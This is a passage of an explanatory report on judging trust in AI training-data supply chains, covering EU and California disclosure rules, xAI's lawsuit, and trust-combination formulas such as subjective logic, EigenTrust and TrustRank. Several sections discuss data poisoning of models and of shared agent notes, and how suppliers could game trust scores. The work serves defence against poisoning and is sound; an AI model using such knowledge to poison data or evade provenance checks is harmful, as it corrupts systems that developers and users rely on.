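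The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, come much closer to an assessment of suppliers. Article 10 requires developers to manage where their data comes from and how they collect, label and clean it. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that developers must also have written procedures for acquiring, labelling, filtering and aggregating data, take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and keep their technical documentation for ten years. Authorities can ask to see these records, but developers will carry out the pre-launch assessment of most standalone systems themselves.

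None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for amending the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

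California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that are publicly available in the state. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026) covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it cleaned or modified them. The developer in the example could probably name only V and W. The law has no enforcement clause of its own (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*), and nobody is responsible for checking the summaries.

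Official guidance goes further but is not binding. In May 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advised organisations to track the provenance of AI data and protect it with hashes and digital signatures. A year later the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what a bill of materials for AI should contain, arranged in seven clusters of elements. These add to the general minimum for software, which several governments updated in July 2026. *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) applies that minimum to AI software too. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group hosted by OASIS, has also published supply-chain guidance, including advice on signing models and records of how they were made. Such guidance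 is most likely to matter when a large customer writes it into a contract.

### Passing duties up the chain

The developer has contracts only with V and W. It can require V to obtain records from A and to make A demand the same of C. Each supplier then has a legal duty to the firm it supplies, though A owes nothing directly to the developer.

The AI Act will make part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 25 requires the developer and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for the system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. The rule seems to cover labelling firms, since they sell a service. It is less clear whether it covers vendors of finished datasets, because the list does not mention data. The article also exempts most free and open-source components.

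Free data is a problem for contracts in general. If C gives its crawl away, as Common Crawl does, A has little bargaining power to get promises about it. C also has no contract with most of the people who wrote the pages. So there tend to be no contractual promises about the data at the point where it enters the chain.

The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners suggests that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. As with a signed provenance record, a supplier can honestly sign such a certificate for data that is poisoned. The certificate is useful mainly because a supplier who may have to pay for a false statement has a reason to check the data before signing, though that reason is weak if the supplier is too small to pay.

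### The case for secrecy

Elon Musk's xAI has made the most prominent case against disclosure. It sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, described in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said the law gives competitors a roadmap to how xAI builds its models. The argument has some merit, because choosing and combining sources takes skill and money, and a rival who knew the exact mix could save much of that work.

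A high-level summary reveals much less than a full recipe, though. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding xAI's claims about its trade secrets too general. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical at a hearing on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, which makes it harder to argue that compliance would ruin a developer.

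Fear of lawsuits is probably just as important. Mahari and colleagues say developers stopped acknowledging their sources partly because of copyright scrutiny and partly because there were so many to attribute. A developer that lists a pirated archive gives the copyright holders evidence against it. But buyers especially need to know before training about any source that would attract lawsuits if named, because removing its influence from a finished model is difficult and expensive.

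Privacy can justify withholding details such as the names of labellers or the contents of users' conversations, but it is a poor reason to withhold a supplier's name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly asks developers which of their services user data came from, without requiring any personal information.

The argument from cost is strongest for old datasets, whose history somebody would have to reconstruct by hand, and much weaker for new ones. A supplier can easily note a source when it adds the data, whereas the annotators who audited those 1,858 datasets had to search several websites and hundreds of papers to recover the same kind of information.

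Most of these objections are to publishing records, and a supplier could meet them by showing its records to customers under a confidentiality agreement. But a middleman who does this also risks losing the customer. If A tells the developer that its dataset is C's crawl with a simple filter applied, the developer may go straight to C next time. A confidentiality agreement doesn't remove that risk, so the firms in the middle of a chain may be the least willing to say where their data came from.

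## How should trust fall along a chain of suppliers?

Even if the developer manages to get a trust figure for every firm between the open web and its own servers, it still has to combine them into one. On the path from C through A to V, the figures are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and three common rules for combining them give quite different answers.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.684 |
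| Minimum | The smallest of the three | 0.8 |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.883 |

A developer with a pass mark of 0.75 would reject V's data under the product rule and accept it under the other two.

### How the handlers fail

The product is the chance that each of the three firms did its step properly, if their failures are independent. Using it to judge the batch also means assuming that any single failure ruins the batch and that no later firm repairs the damage.

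The minimum is right when failures coincide as much as possible. A fails on 20% of batches, and if all of C's and V's failures fall within that 20%, the other 80% arrive sound. Something close to this could happen if all three firms mishandle the same pages, for instance because nobody at any of them reads the language. At the other extreme, if the failures never coincide, they spoil 10%, 20% and 5% of the batches, which leaves 65% sound.

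If any failure ruins a batch, the chance that the batch is sound is between 0.65 and 0.8, depending on how the failures overlap. The average, 0.883, is above that range.

The product is too low when a later firm catches earlier mistakes. If V tests what it buys and throws away half of the bad batches but none of the good ones, the chance that a delivered batch is sound rises from 0.684 to about 0.80. The minimum ignores the length of the chain. Ten firms at 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95, but if their failures are independent, only about 60% of batches would come through all ten steps sound.

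Under all three rules, V can gain by leaving A out of the record. If V claims to have bought directly from C, the product rises to 0.855, the minimum to 0.9 and the average to 0.925. A developer that scores only the handlers it is told about will therefore tend to favour suppliers with incomplete records, unless it penalises the gaps.

### How averages and points hide a bad step

The average's other fault is that good steps make up for bad ones. If A's figure were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the product would fall to 0.17 and the minimum to 0.2, but the average would still be 0.68. V could then raise the average to 0.84, without changing the product or the minimum, by routing the data through three resellers that do nothing and score 1 each.

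Adding up points has the same effect. Dell Technologies' *Building the First Data Confidence Fabric* describes the prototype behind Project Alvarium, an open-source effort to attach confidence scores to data from sensors and other connected devices. Simulated readings started at 0 and gained points toward a "Perfect 10" from five safeguards: a signature from a security chip, a block on requests from unapproved software, a provenance record, tamper-resistant storage and an entry on a blockchain.

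If each of the five safeguards earned two points, a reading with a failed signature could still score 8 out of 10. A reading from a broken thermometer could score 10, because the safeguards check the reading's origin and integrity, not whether the temperature is right. Dell used addition only as a demonstration and left the real scoring methods to later collaboration. Project Alvarium now publishes example applications that calculate a score from such annotations.

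Weighted sums also hide failures. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores add-ons that give AI agents new abilities, such as searching files. By default, an add-on's own score is 30% provenance, 30% code analysis, 20% popularity and age, and 20% security history. An add-on with critical violations in its code gets 0 for code analysis but still totals 0.7 if the rest is perfect. If it has no dependencies to lower that score, it falls in the "community verified" band.

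A developer can avoid this by making essential checks into conditions. If a signature fails, it rejects the batch, whatever the other scores are.

### Passing data on and changing it

A handler can affect the integrity and reliability of data differently, so the developer needs a separate figure for each. If V resells A's files unchanged and the developer checks them against A's signed root, V's integrity factor is 1, even if V is dishonest. Adding ten more such resellers would not lower the integrity figure. V could still lower reliability by picking the worst files or selling an old copy.

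When a firm filters or rewrites data, nobody earlier in the chain has vouched for the result. A filter that drops pages with many rare words might delete most of the medical text, and an automatic spelling corrector might change the names of drugs. But firms filter data to improve it, and a trust score that is multiplied by a number below 1 at each step can't rise to reflect an improvement.

The solution is to give each handler two figures: the chance that its output is sound when its input was sound, and the chance that its output is sound when its input was not. Suppose A keeps 95% of C's sound batches sound and repairs 60% of the unsound ones. The chance that A's output is sound is then

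0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915

which is better than the 0.9 that A started with. The product rule is the special case in which the second figure is zero.

*Provenance-based Belief* (Chapman, Blaustein and Elsaesser, 2010) gives every handler a small table of probabilities for what they will report, given what they received. In its example, an embassy intern forwards a health ministry's report about a suspected outbreak of dengue haemorrhagic fever near Kilimanjaro. A good intern always passes on what the ministry wrote. A careless one reports an outbreak 80% of the time when the ministry did, and 40% of the time when it did not.

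An older formula separates passing on from changing, but handles the changes less well. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2008), in *Trust Evaluation of Data Provenance*, leave an item's score alone when a handler merely passes it on without error. When a handler derives something new, they compute

score = (*w* × handler's score + average score of the inputs) / 2

where *w* is a weight that depends on the operation. With *w* set to 1, A's dataset scores (0.8 + 0.9) / 2, or 0.85. If V then processes it as well, the result is (0.95 + 0.85) / 2, or 0.9. The score has gone up along the chain only because V is good at its own job. Even if A's score were 0, V's dataset would come out at 0.70.

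Dai and colleagues define a score as the probability that an item is correct, but this formula doesn't behave like a probability. A smaller *w* would not help much, because it would also lower the scores of perfect handlers working on perfect inputs. Their full method adjusts the result by comparing similar and conflicting items. They tested how fast it ran on up to 50,000 synthetic items, but left evaluating the quality of the scores for later.

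### When a handler merges several sources

Aggregators usually have more than one supplier, so a rule for a single line of firms isn't enough. Lim, Moon and Bertino (2010), in *Provenance-based Trustworthiness Assessment in Sensor Networks*, take the minimum along a path and an average where sources merge. Their algorithm starts at the final recipient and works back towards the sources:

1. For an original source, return its own score.
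2. For a handler with one supplier, find the supplier's result and return either that or the handler's own score, whichever is lower.
3. For a handler with several suppliers, average their results and return either that average or the handler's own score, whichever is lower.

On the path in the example, C returns 0.9. A's own score is lower, at 0.8, so A returns 0.8. V's own score is higher, at 0.95, so V also returns 0.8. Now suppose A also buys a forum archive that scores 0.4. The two sources average 0.65, which becomes the result for both A and V. If the archive scored 0.7 instead, the sources would average 0.8 and the final result would be 0.8, the same as without the archive.

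Averaging the sources' scores makes sense for sensors, where a relay may well report the mean of several readings. For training data, the average estimates the share of sound records only if the sources contribute equal amounts. If the forum archive, which scored 0.4, supplied nine tenths of the pages, an average weighted by pages would be 0.45 rather than 0.65. Neither average helps much against data poisoning, because a few harmful examples may be enough to do damage, so the developer should care about the worst source.

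Lim and colleagues warn that their scores are mainly for comparing items and the absolute values depend on the application. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the batches are sound. They also exclude networks where one source reaches the recipient by two routes, which they considered rare. In the example, C and A reach the developer through both V and W, and combining the two routes is a separate problem.

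### Path scores for AI agents

Two systems from 2026 apply similar rules to AI agents, though neither rates training data. Bhardwaj multiplies an add-on's own score by the lowest score among everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. For V this would give 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is between the plain product and the minimum. Because only the lowest score is used, a component needed by two others counts only once, and one dependency at 0.8 lowers the result as much as ten dependencies at 0.8 would.

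Bhardwaj proves that better evidence about an add-on never lowers its score, and confirms this in ten constructed scenarios. This property is desirable, but it follows from adding and multiplying non-negative numbers and doesn't show that add-ons with high scores are safer.

The other system, *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), manages notes that several language-model agents share. Agents often summarise one another's notes, and a summary may not mention that its source was poisoned. MAP-Graph traces each note back to its sources and scores it by multiplying six factors, including the lowest trust score among the sources, the reliability of the agent that wrote the note, and whether the reader has permission to see it. It multiplies the score by 0.25 if an ancestor of the note is untrusted or poisoned. Summarising a note lowers the factor for changes by 0.10, but that factor can't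 fall below 0.35.

On 2,700 synthetic tasks, turning off this propagation of trust raised the share of unsafe actions from 1.52% to 8.56%. Tracing ancestry clearly helped in that setting, where the tasks came with labels for trust and access. But the comparison turned the whole mechanism on or off, so it doesn't support the particular constants. One of them seems unwise for a data market. A note with no recorded source gets a source score of 0.80, so a supplier whose source is rated 0.7 would score higher by not recording it.

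### Trusting what one firm says about another

Each firm that handles the data can damage it. The developer also depends on a chain of statements about those firms, because its score for A may come from V. If V is a poor judge, the developer has learned less about A, but A's data is no worse. Multiplying A's score by V's score as a judge would wrongly treat V's poor judgment as damage to A's data.

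Subjective logic, a method that Audun Jøsang developed, keeps them apart by splitting trust into three parts that add up to 1. Belief is the weight of evidence that the data is sound, disbelief is the weight of evidence that it isn't, and uncertainty is the weight left over for lack of evidence. With *r* good batches and *s* bad ones, a common version is:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
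uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Seven good batches out of eight give A a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. To get a single score, the developer multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, which is the chance it would assign with no evidence, and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 1/2, A scores 0.7 + (1/2 × 0.2) = 0.8, the same as under the beta rule.

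Suppose V has seen those eight batches and the developer has not. The developer has, however, checked eight of V's past recommendations and found six sound, so its trust in V as a judge is 0.6 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. The standard discounting rule, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) sets out, multiplies V's belief and disbelief about A by the developer's belief in V. Everything else becomes uncertainty:

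belief = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
disbelief = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
uncertainty = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The developer's score for A is 0.42 + 0.26, or 0.68. This is not far below 0.8, but more than half of the opinion is now uncertainty. Replacing A's 0.8 with 0.68 in the product for the whole path lowers the result from 0.684 to 0.58.

The difference from multiplication is much larger for longer chains of recommendation. The next table assumes every recommender is as good a judge as V.

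| Recommenders between the developer and A | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Multiplying trust along a long chain produces what looks like strong evidence against A, even though nobody in the chain has said anything bad about A. Discounting produces uncertainty instead, which seems clearly better because a fifth-hand rumour is a reason to look for better evidence.

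It has two drawbacks. First, the score at the end of a long chain depends almost entirely on the chosen base rate. With a base rate of 0.1, the last row would score 0.15 instead of 0.52. A developer should also look at the uncertainty and treat high uncertainty as a reason to test the data. Second, warnings weaken along the chain as fast as praise does. If the firm closest to A had a disbelief of 0.9, only 0.07 of it would reach a developer five recommenders away, so a supplier that finds a serious fault should tell every customer directly.

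Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues derive several alternatives to the standard discounting rule in *Subjective logic operators in trust assessment*, starting from properties that such a rule ought to have. Researchers have no agreed benchmark for choosing among these rules, partly because people differ in how far they trust a friend of a friend.

Subjective logic is one of the few methods here that researchers have applied to AI training data. *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rate whole datasets. Its test case is bias, which may not be visible in any single record. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) follows trust from the training data into a neural network. It attaches an opinion to each parameter, a number that the network adjusts during training, and uses these opinions to discount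 the trust in each input. As with V's recommendations, an unreliable parameter makes the result more uncertain without adding disbelief.

In one experiment, the group poisoned some of the data for the digit 6 and then trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. The network recognised clean 3s and 6s about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem, but its predictions of 3 had a trust of 0.88 and its predictions of 6 only 0.50. For this result, the system was given information about which data to distrust. When it instead estimated its opinions about the inputs from the data, a smaller gap remained (0.78 against 0.50).

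The combination rule also affects these results. During training, PaTAS combines two disbeliefs *x* and *y* as *x* + *y* − *xy*, so even slight distrust builds up. A disbelief of 0.01, combined 500 times, reaches 0.99. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that this formula partly explains their finding that distrust does more damage than uncertainty, and they regard it as a deliberate safety margin.

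### Does trust expire?

Some systems also lower a score as time passes. Bhardwaj multiplies an add-on's score by *e* to the power −0.01*t*, where *t* is the number of days since its last update, so the score halves about every 69 days without an update. An add-on that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.35 after 90 days and 0.14 after 180.

There is a decent case for lowering trust in software over time. The systems around an add-on keep changing and attackers keep finding flaws, so unmaintained code becomes more dangerous even if it stays the same. But a single rate of 0.01 a day can't be right for all data. A signed collection of nineteenth-century novels is as accurate after 90 days as it was on the first, while a list of current drug prices may be out of date within a week.

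An old record of good work is weaker evidence than a recent one, but it is not evidence of bad work. The developer can account for age with Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor, which shrinks the counts of good and bad batches instead of the score. Take a supplier with 16 good batches out of 18, which also scores 0.85. If the developer shrinks both counts at a rate of 0.01 a day, after 90 days the score falls to 0.81 and the uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.21. With no further deliveries, the score would drift towards a newcomer's score of 1/2 rather than towards 0.

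A supplier's silence is evidence of unreliability only if unreliable suppliers are more likely than reliable ones to go silent. That may be true when a supplier stops issuing the monthly corrections it promised, or says nothing after someone reports a fault in its data. It's much less plausible for a finished archive that nobody planned to revise.

Bhardwaj's system recomputes all four signals when an add-on changes, but because each update resets the clock, even a trivial change removes the penalty for age. An update can also introduce something harmful. Each new version of a dataset should therefore be tested, and an unchanged version that has already passed its tests may be the safer choice.

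### Where the starting figures come from

All of these rules need starting trust values. Dai and colleagues base theirs on what users already know about each provider. Lim and colleagues start every sensor at 1 in their experiments and correct the value using later readings, which would be generous to an unknown data vendor. PaTAS takes opinions about its inputs and labels as given. These can come from provenance or estimates from the data, and if neither is available, PaTAS starts from complete uncertainty.

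Chapman and colleagues object that researchers keep designing ways to use trust scores on the assumption that someone will supply them. They add that one accuracy figure per source would not be enough, because a source's accuracy is not the probability that its report is true. Suppose 1% of batches contain poison, and V's test flags 90% of the poisoned batches and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 batches, it flags 9 that are poisoned and 99 that are clean, so only one warning in twelve is correct even though the test classifies 90% of batches correctly. To interpret a warning, the developer needs to know how often the test flags poisoned batches, how often it flags clean ones, and how common poison is. A provenance record contains none of these.

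Their own method needs even more figures than the methods they criticise. They suggest asking experts for these rates, which is laborious and open to bias, or learning them from checked results, which are scarce for rare events. They are also exploring whether sources of the same class could share a rate. Until better information is available, they give every process a default table based on another assumption, that the process is right 90% of the time.

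I think the objection is largely correct. In the example, A's 0.8 comes from only eight batches and has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Lowering or raising A's figure by that much changes the product for the whole path to 0.58 or 0.79. That range is wider than the gap between the product and the minimum, so the developer would gain more from checking another twenty of A's batches than from finding a better formula.

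If the developer counts the good and bad batches that V delivers, the count already includes the faults of C and A, so multiplying by their scores would count those faults twice. The count estimates the reliability of the whole path without a rule for combining scores, but it can't show which firm is at fault. To score V's own step, the developer has to compare what V received with what it delivered. That requires access to A's data, which V has a commercial reason not to give.

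## How can suppliers be scored when they vouch for one another?

The developer may have no access to A's data, but V and W buy from A and can give their opinions of the data. Other suppliers may have opinions too. A vouching graph records these opinions as a network in which each point is a supplier and weighted arrows show who vouches for whom.

A good supplier's opinion should presumably count for more than a bad one's. But if V and A vouch for each other, the developer needs each one's score to work out the other's.

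A circular definition can still have an answer. Suppose V's score must be half of A's, and A's must be 0.3 plus half of V's. Scores of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for V satisfy both rules. These values are called a fixed point because applying the rules to them gives the same values. A computer can often find a fixed point by starting from a guess and applying the rules repeatedly.

### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied this idea to file sharing, where people download files from strangers and some of the files are fakes. Each member *i* starts with its own dealings with every other member *j*:

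*s*ᵢⱼ = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads

It then sets negative totals to zero and divides by the sum, a step called normalisation:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

Every member now has one unit of vouching to share out. Without this limit, a dishonest member could give its friends a million points each.

Member *i* learns about a stranger *k* by asking the members it has dealt with and weighting each answer by its trust in whoever gave it. The result is Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼₖ. If *C* is the table of all the *c* values, this amounts to multiplying *i*'s own opinions by *C*ᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying again brings in the opinions of friends of friends. If repeated multiplication converges to the same scores *t* for every member, then *t* = *C*ᵀ*t*. Such a *t* is an eigenvector of *C*ᵀ, which gives the method its name.

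Repeated multiplication is guaranteed to converge on one set of scores only if chains of vouching lead from every member to every other, and if the pattern of vouching doesn't make the scores alternate forever. Real networks can easily break the first condition, because a group whose members vouch only for one another would receive score from outside and never pass any back.

Kamvar and colleagues therefore send a fixed share *a* of the score back to the anchors in every round. An anchor is a party trusted from the start, which they call a pre-trusted peer. The full rule is

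*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *a*·*p*

where *p* divides 1 among the anchors and gives everyone else 0. A member that vouches for nobody counts as vouching for the anchors. For any *a* above 0, each round shrinks the total remaining error to at most 1 − *a* times its previous size, so the scores converge from any starting point. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

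A supplier's score is the share of time an imaginary inspector, walking from supplier to supplier, would spend there in the long run. At each step, the inspector usually follows one of the current supplier's arrows, choosing each arrow with its probability *c*. With probability *a*, the inspector instead returns to an anchor. A supplier scores 0 if no chain of vouching leads to it from an anchor.

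### Four suppliers and one anchor

Suppose that a new firm, X, joins A, V and W. A has audited its two customers' finished data and vouches equally for V and W. V vouches only for A, W vouches equally for A and X, and X vouches only for W. With A as the only anchor and *a* = 0.2, the scores must satisfy:

A = 0.8 × (V + W/2) + 0.2
V = 0.8 × A/2
W = 0.8 × (A/2 + X)
X = 0.8 × W/2

The computation starts with the whole score at A:

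| Round | A | V | W | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.272 | 0.400 | 0.032 |
| Final | 0.450 | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.106 |

The scores swing because every arrow leads from A or X to V or W, or the other way. The return to the anchor shrinks the swing by a fifth in each round, and after 29 rounds every score is within 0.0005 of its final value. Without that return, the scores would keep swinging forever.

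V and W get the same amount from A, and W scores higher only because X vouches for it. But X's score comes entirely from W. If W stopped vouching for X and gave its whole unit to A, X would fall to 0 and V and W would each score 0.222. W therefore gains by vouching for a firm that vouches back, which is an obvious way for dishonest suppliers to raise their scores.

The choice of anchor matters even more:

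| Anchor | A | V | W | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.106 |
| V | 0.360 | 0.344 | 0.212 | 0.085 |
| W | 0.265 | 0.106 | 0.450 | 0.180 |
| X | 0.212 | 0.085 | 0.360 | 0.344 |
| All four equally | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.321 | 0.179 |

Swapping A with W and V with X would leave the arrows in this graph unchanged, so the vouching alone gives no reason to prefer A to W. The two tie when all four firms are anchors. A's whole lead in the first row comes from the developer's decision to trust A.

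### The 2003 simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated file-sharing network. In the main tests, the network had 63 honest members, three of them anchors, and malicious members made up between 0% and 70% of the total. The malicious members always supplied fakes and connected themselves to the best-connected members. Honest members supplied a fake by mistake 5% of the time. Each member picked its sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, but kept a 10% chance of trying a member with a score of 0 so that newcomers could build a record.

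When 40% of the members were malicious and vouched for one another, the scores cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Most of the remaining fakes were honest mistakes. In another test, with 53 honest members and 20 malicious ones, the malicious members did better by supplying genuine files half the time, and 28% of downloads were fakes.

The simulations also showed a danger in always buying from the top-ranked supplier. In a network of 20 honest members, one ended up supplying nearly every file it could, because each download raised its score and brought it more downloads. A different member took the lead in each run, so the lead was largely luck. Choosing suppliers in proportion to their scores kept each member's share of downloads close to what it would have been without scores.

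These results apply only partly to training data. Someone who downloads a fake song finds out when they play it, but a developer may never notice a poisoned batch, and without that feedback the local scores are wrong from the start. Kamvar and colleagues also say that EigenTrust does not deal with a member who slips a virus into one download in a hundred, an attack much like data poisoning.

### PageRank and TrustRank

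EigenTrust is related to PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998 for ranking web pages. PageRank treats a link as a vote and divides each page's vote equally among the pages it links to. It has no chosen anchors and spreads the share that EigenTrust would return to them equally over all pages. The last row of the anchor table therefore shows PageRank scores for the four suppliers, with a returned share of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.15. As *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) points out, PageRank does not explicitly consider trust, and a page can attract links for many other reasons.

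Spammers exploited this by creating thousands of pages that linked to the page they wanted to promote. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) responded by returning the score only to sites that a person had checked. They reasoned that good sites seldom link to spam, although spam often links to good sites.

They tested the method on the search engine AltaVista's index of 31 million sites, using 178 anchors. To compare it with PageRank, they sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each. One of the three examined these 1,000 sites by hand and could classify 748 of them, 135 as spam. TrustRank's top five groups, made the same size as PageRank's, contained almost no spam. Spam made up nearly 20% of the sites in PageRank's second group and half of those in its ninth and tenth.

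TrustRank was much less useful further down its ranking. Of the classified sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, barely more than the 82% in the whole sample. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of 0 whether they were good or bad, unless they were anchors. A new data vendor that no one has vouched for would be in the same position.

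### Choosing the anchors

Kamvar and colleagues suggest using very few anchors, such as a network's designers and first members, who have little motive to harm it. They warn that even one anchor in a malicious group would compromise the scores, but they leave the question of how to choose anchors to others.

An anchor is most useful if its trust can reach many other sites, so Gyöngyi and colleagues ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites that link to many sites that link to many more. The top of this list was full of spam, partly because spammers had copied a large web directory with all its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, kept the 7,900 or so that appeared in a major web directory, and examined the first 1,250 by hand. They chose 178 that were free of spam and controlled by an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government agency or company,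 which made them less likely to turn to spam later.

A developer could choose anchors among data suppliers in much the same way. Reach matters because an anchor that vouches for no one does nothing for other suppliers' scores. If A were the only anchor and vouched for no one, it would keep the entire score and V, W and X would all get 0. A careful auditor with many clients might therefore be a better anchor than an excellent publisher that knows only its own archive. The developer should also recompute the scores with each anchor removed in turn, since a ranking that depends on one anchor is only as reliable as the decision to trust that firm.

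### One score for two kinds of trust

EigenTrust gives each party a single score for both direct and referral trust. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that members who are honest about their files are probably honest about their ratings. That is plausible for file sharing, where rating a download takes little skill, but less so for data vendors, which can be honest without being good judges of other firms' data.

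*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) partly separates endorsements from feedback on actual dealings. Its system, RepuLink, records each in its own graph and computes reputation from a weighted mixture of both. When a party receives bad feedback, RepuLink also penalises its endorsers, then their endorsers, with the penalty shrinking by a fixed factor at each step. If the factor is 0.5 and V has endorsed only A, V takes half of A's penalty, and a firm that has endorsed only V takes a quarter. Rewards for good feedback pass back in the same way.

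Wu and Konstantinidis name data markets as one use for such systems, and report that RepuLink did better than five other models on real-world datasets. But its penalties and rewards depend on the total amount of bad and good feedback, and both level off as the totals grow. For a very busy supplier, the penalties and rewards nearly cancel out, whether 1% or 40% of its deliveries were bad. RepuLink also gives each party a single reputation, so a vendor that endorses unreliable suppliers loses standing for its own data.

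### Scores that differ by observer

EigenTrust's scores are the same for everyone, but a supplier may serve one customer well and another badly. Kamvar and colleagues let each member mix the shared scores with its own experience:

personal score = *d* × shared score + (1 − *d*) × own normalised score

Suppose the developer's own purchases give V a normalised score of 0.8 and W 0.2. With *d* = 0.5, V's personal score is 0.49 and W's is 0.23, so V ranks above W, the reverse of their order in the shared ranking.

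Observers can also choose their own anchors. A developer that trusts X would get quite a different ranking from one that trusts A, even with the same vouching graph, as the anchor table shows. This may be better than a single public ranking if both developers have good reasons for their choices, but a supplier would then have no single score to advertise.

Scores can also vary by purpose. Topic-Sensitive PageRank (2002) computes a separate set of scores for each topic by returning the score to pages about that topic. *TrustFlow* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, giving each a list of reputation scores instead of one, so that expertise in medicine does not count as expertise in data science. Separate scores for each purpose would also help data buyers, though each score would rest on less evidence.

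### What normalisation destroys

EigenTrust's scores add up to 1 across the network, so they can't be probabilities that each supplier's data is sound. If 1,000 suppliers vouched evenly for one another and all were anchors, each would score 0.001, whether they were all equally good or all equally bad. Multiplying V's 0.180 by other firms' chances of passing on sound data would therefore be a mistake.

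Ideally, 70 out of every 100 sites with a score of 0.7 would be good. Gyöngyi and colleagues judged this very hard to achieve, so they settled for scores that put sites in the right order.

Even the ranking can mislead, because normalisation discards the amount of experience behind a vouch. If X has bought one good batch from W and dealt with nobody else, it gives W its entire unit of trust. V also gives A its entire unit, perhaps after checking 1,000 batches. The two vouches count equally before they are weighted by the scores of X and V.

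Subtracting bad dealings from good ones also loses the success rate. A supplier with 10 good batches and none bad has the same balance, 10, as one with 110 good and 100 bad. RepuLink avoids this by dividing the balance by the total feedback, which equals the number of batches if each carries equal weight. The first supplier then gets 1 and the second about 0.05. But like EigenTrust, RepuLink then sets negative values to zero and normalises the rest.

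The original supply chain shows this effect if the developer is the only anchor and every party vouches for the firms it buys from. The developer vouches equally for V and W, both give their whole unit to A, and A gives its whole unit to C. With *a* = 0.2, V and W score 0.14 each, A scores 0.22 and C scores 0.17. A ranks highest of the four suppliers because both vendors buy only from it, even though it has the lowest chance of passing on sound data.

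Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, make a similar criticism with an example in which Alice has rated Bob, Charlie and David 1,000 times each:

| Scenario | Seller | Positive | Neutral | Negative | EigenTrust | Simone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 1 | 999 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5005 |
| 1 | Charlie | 9 | 991 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5045 |
| 1 | David | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.05 |
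| 2 | Bob | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Charlie | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | David | 200 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 0.5 |

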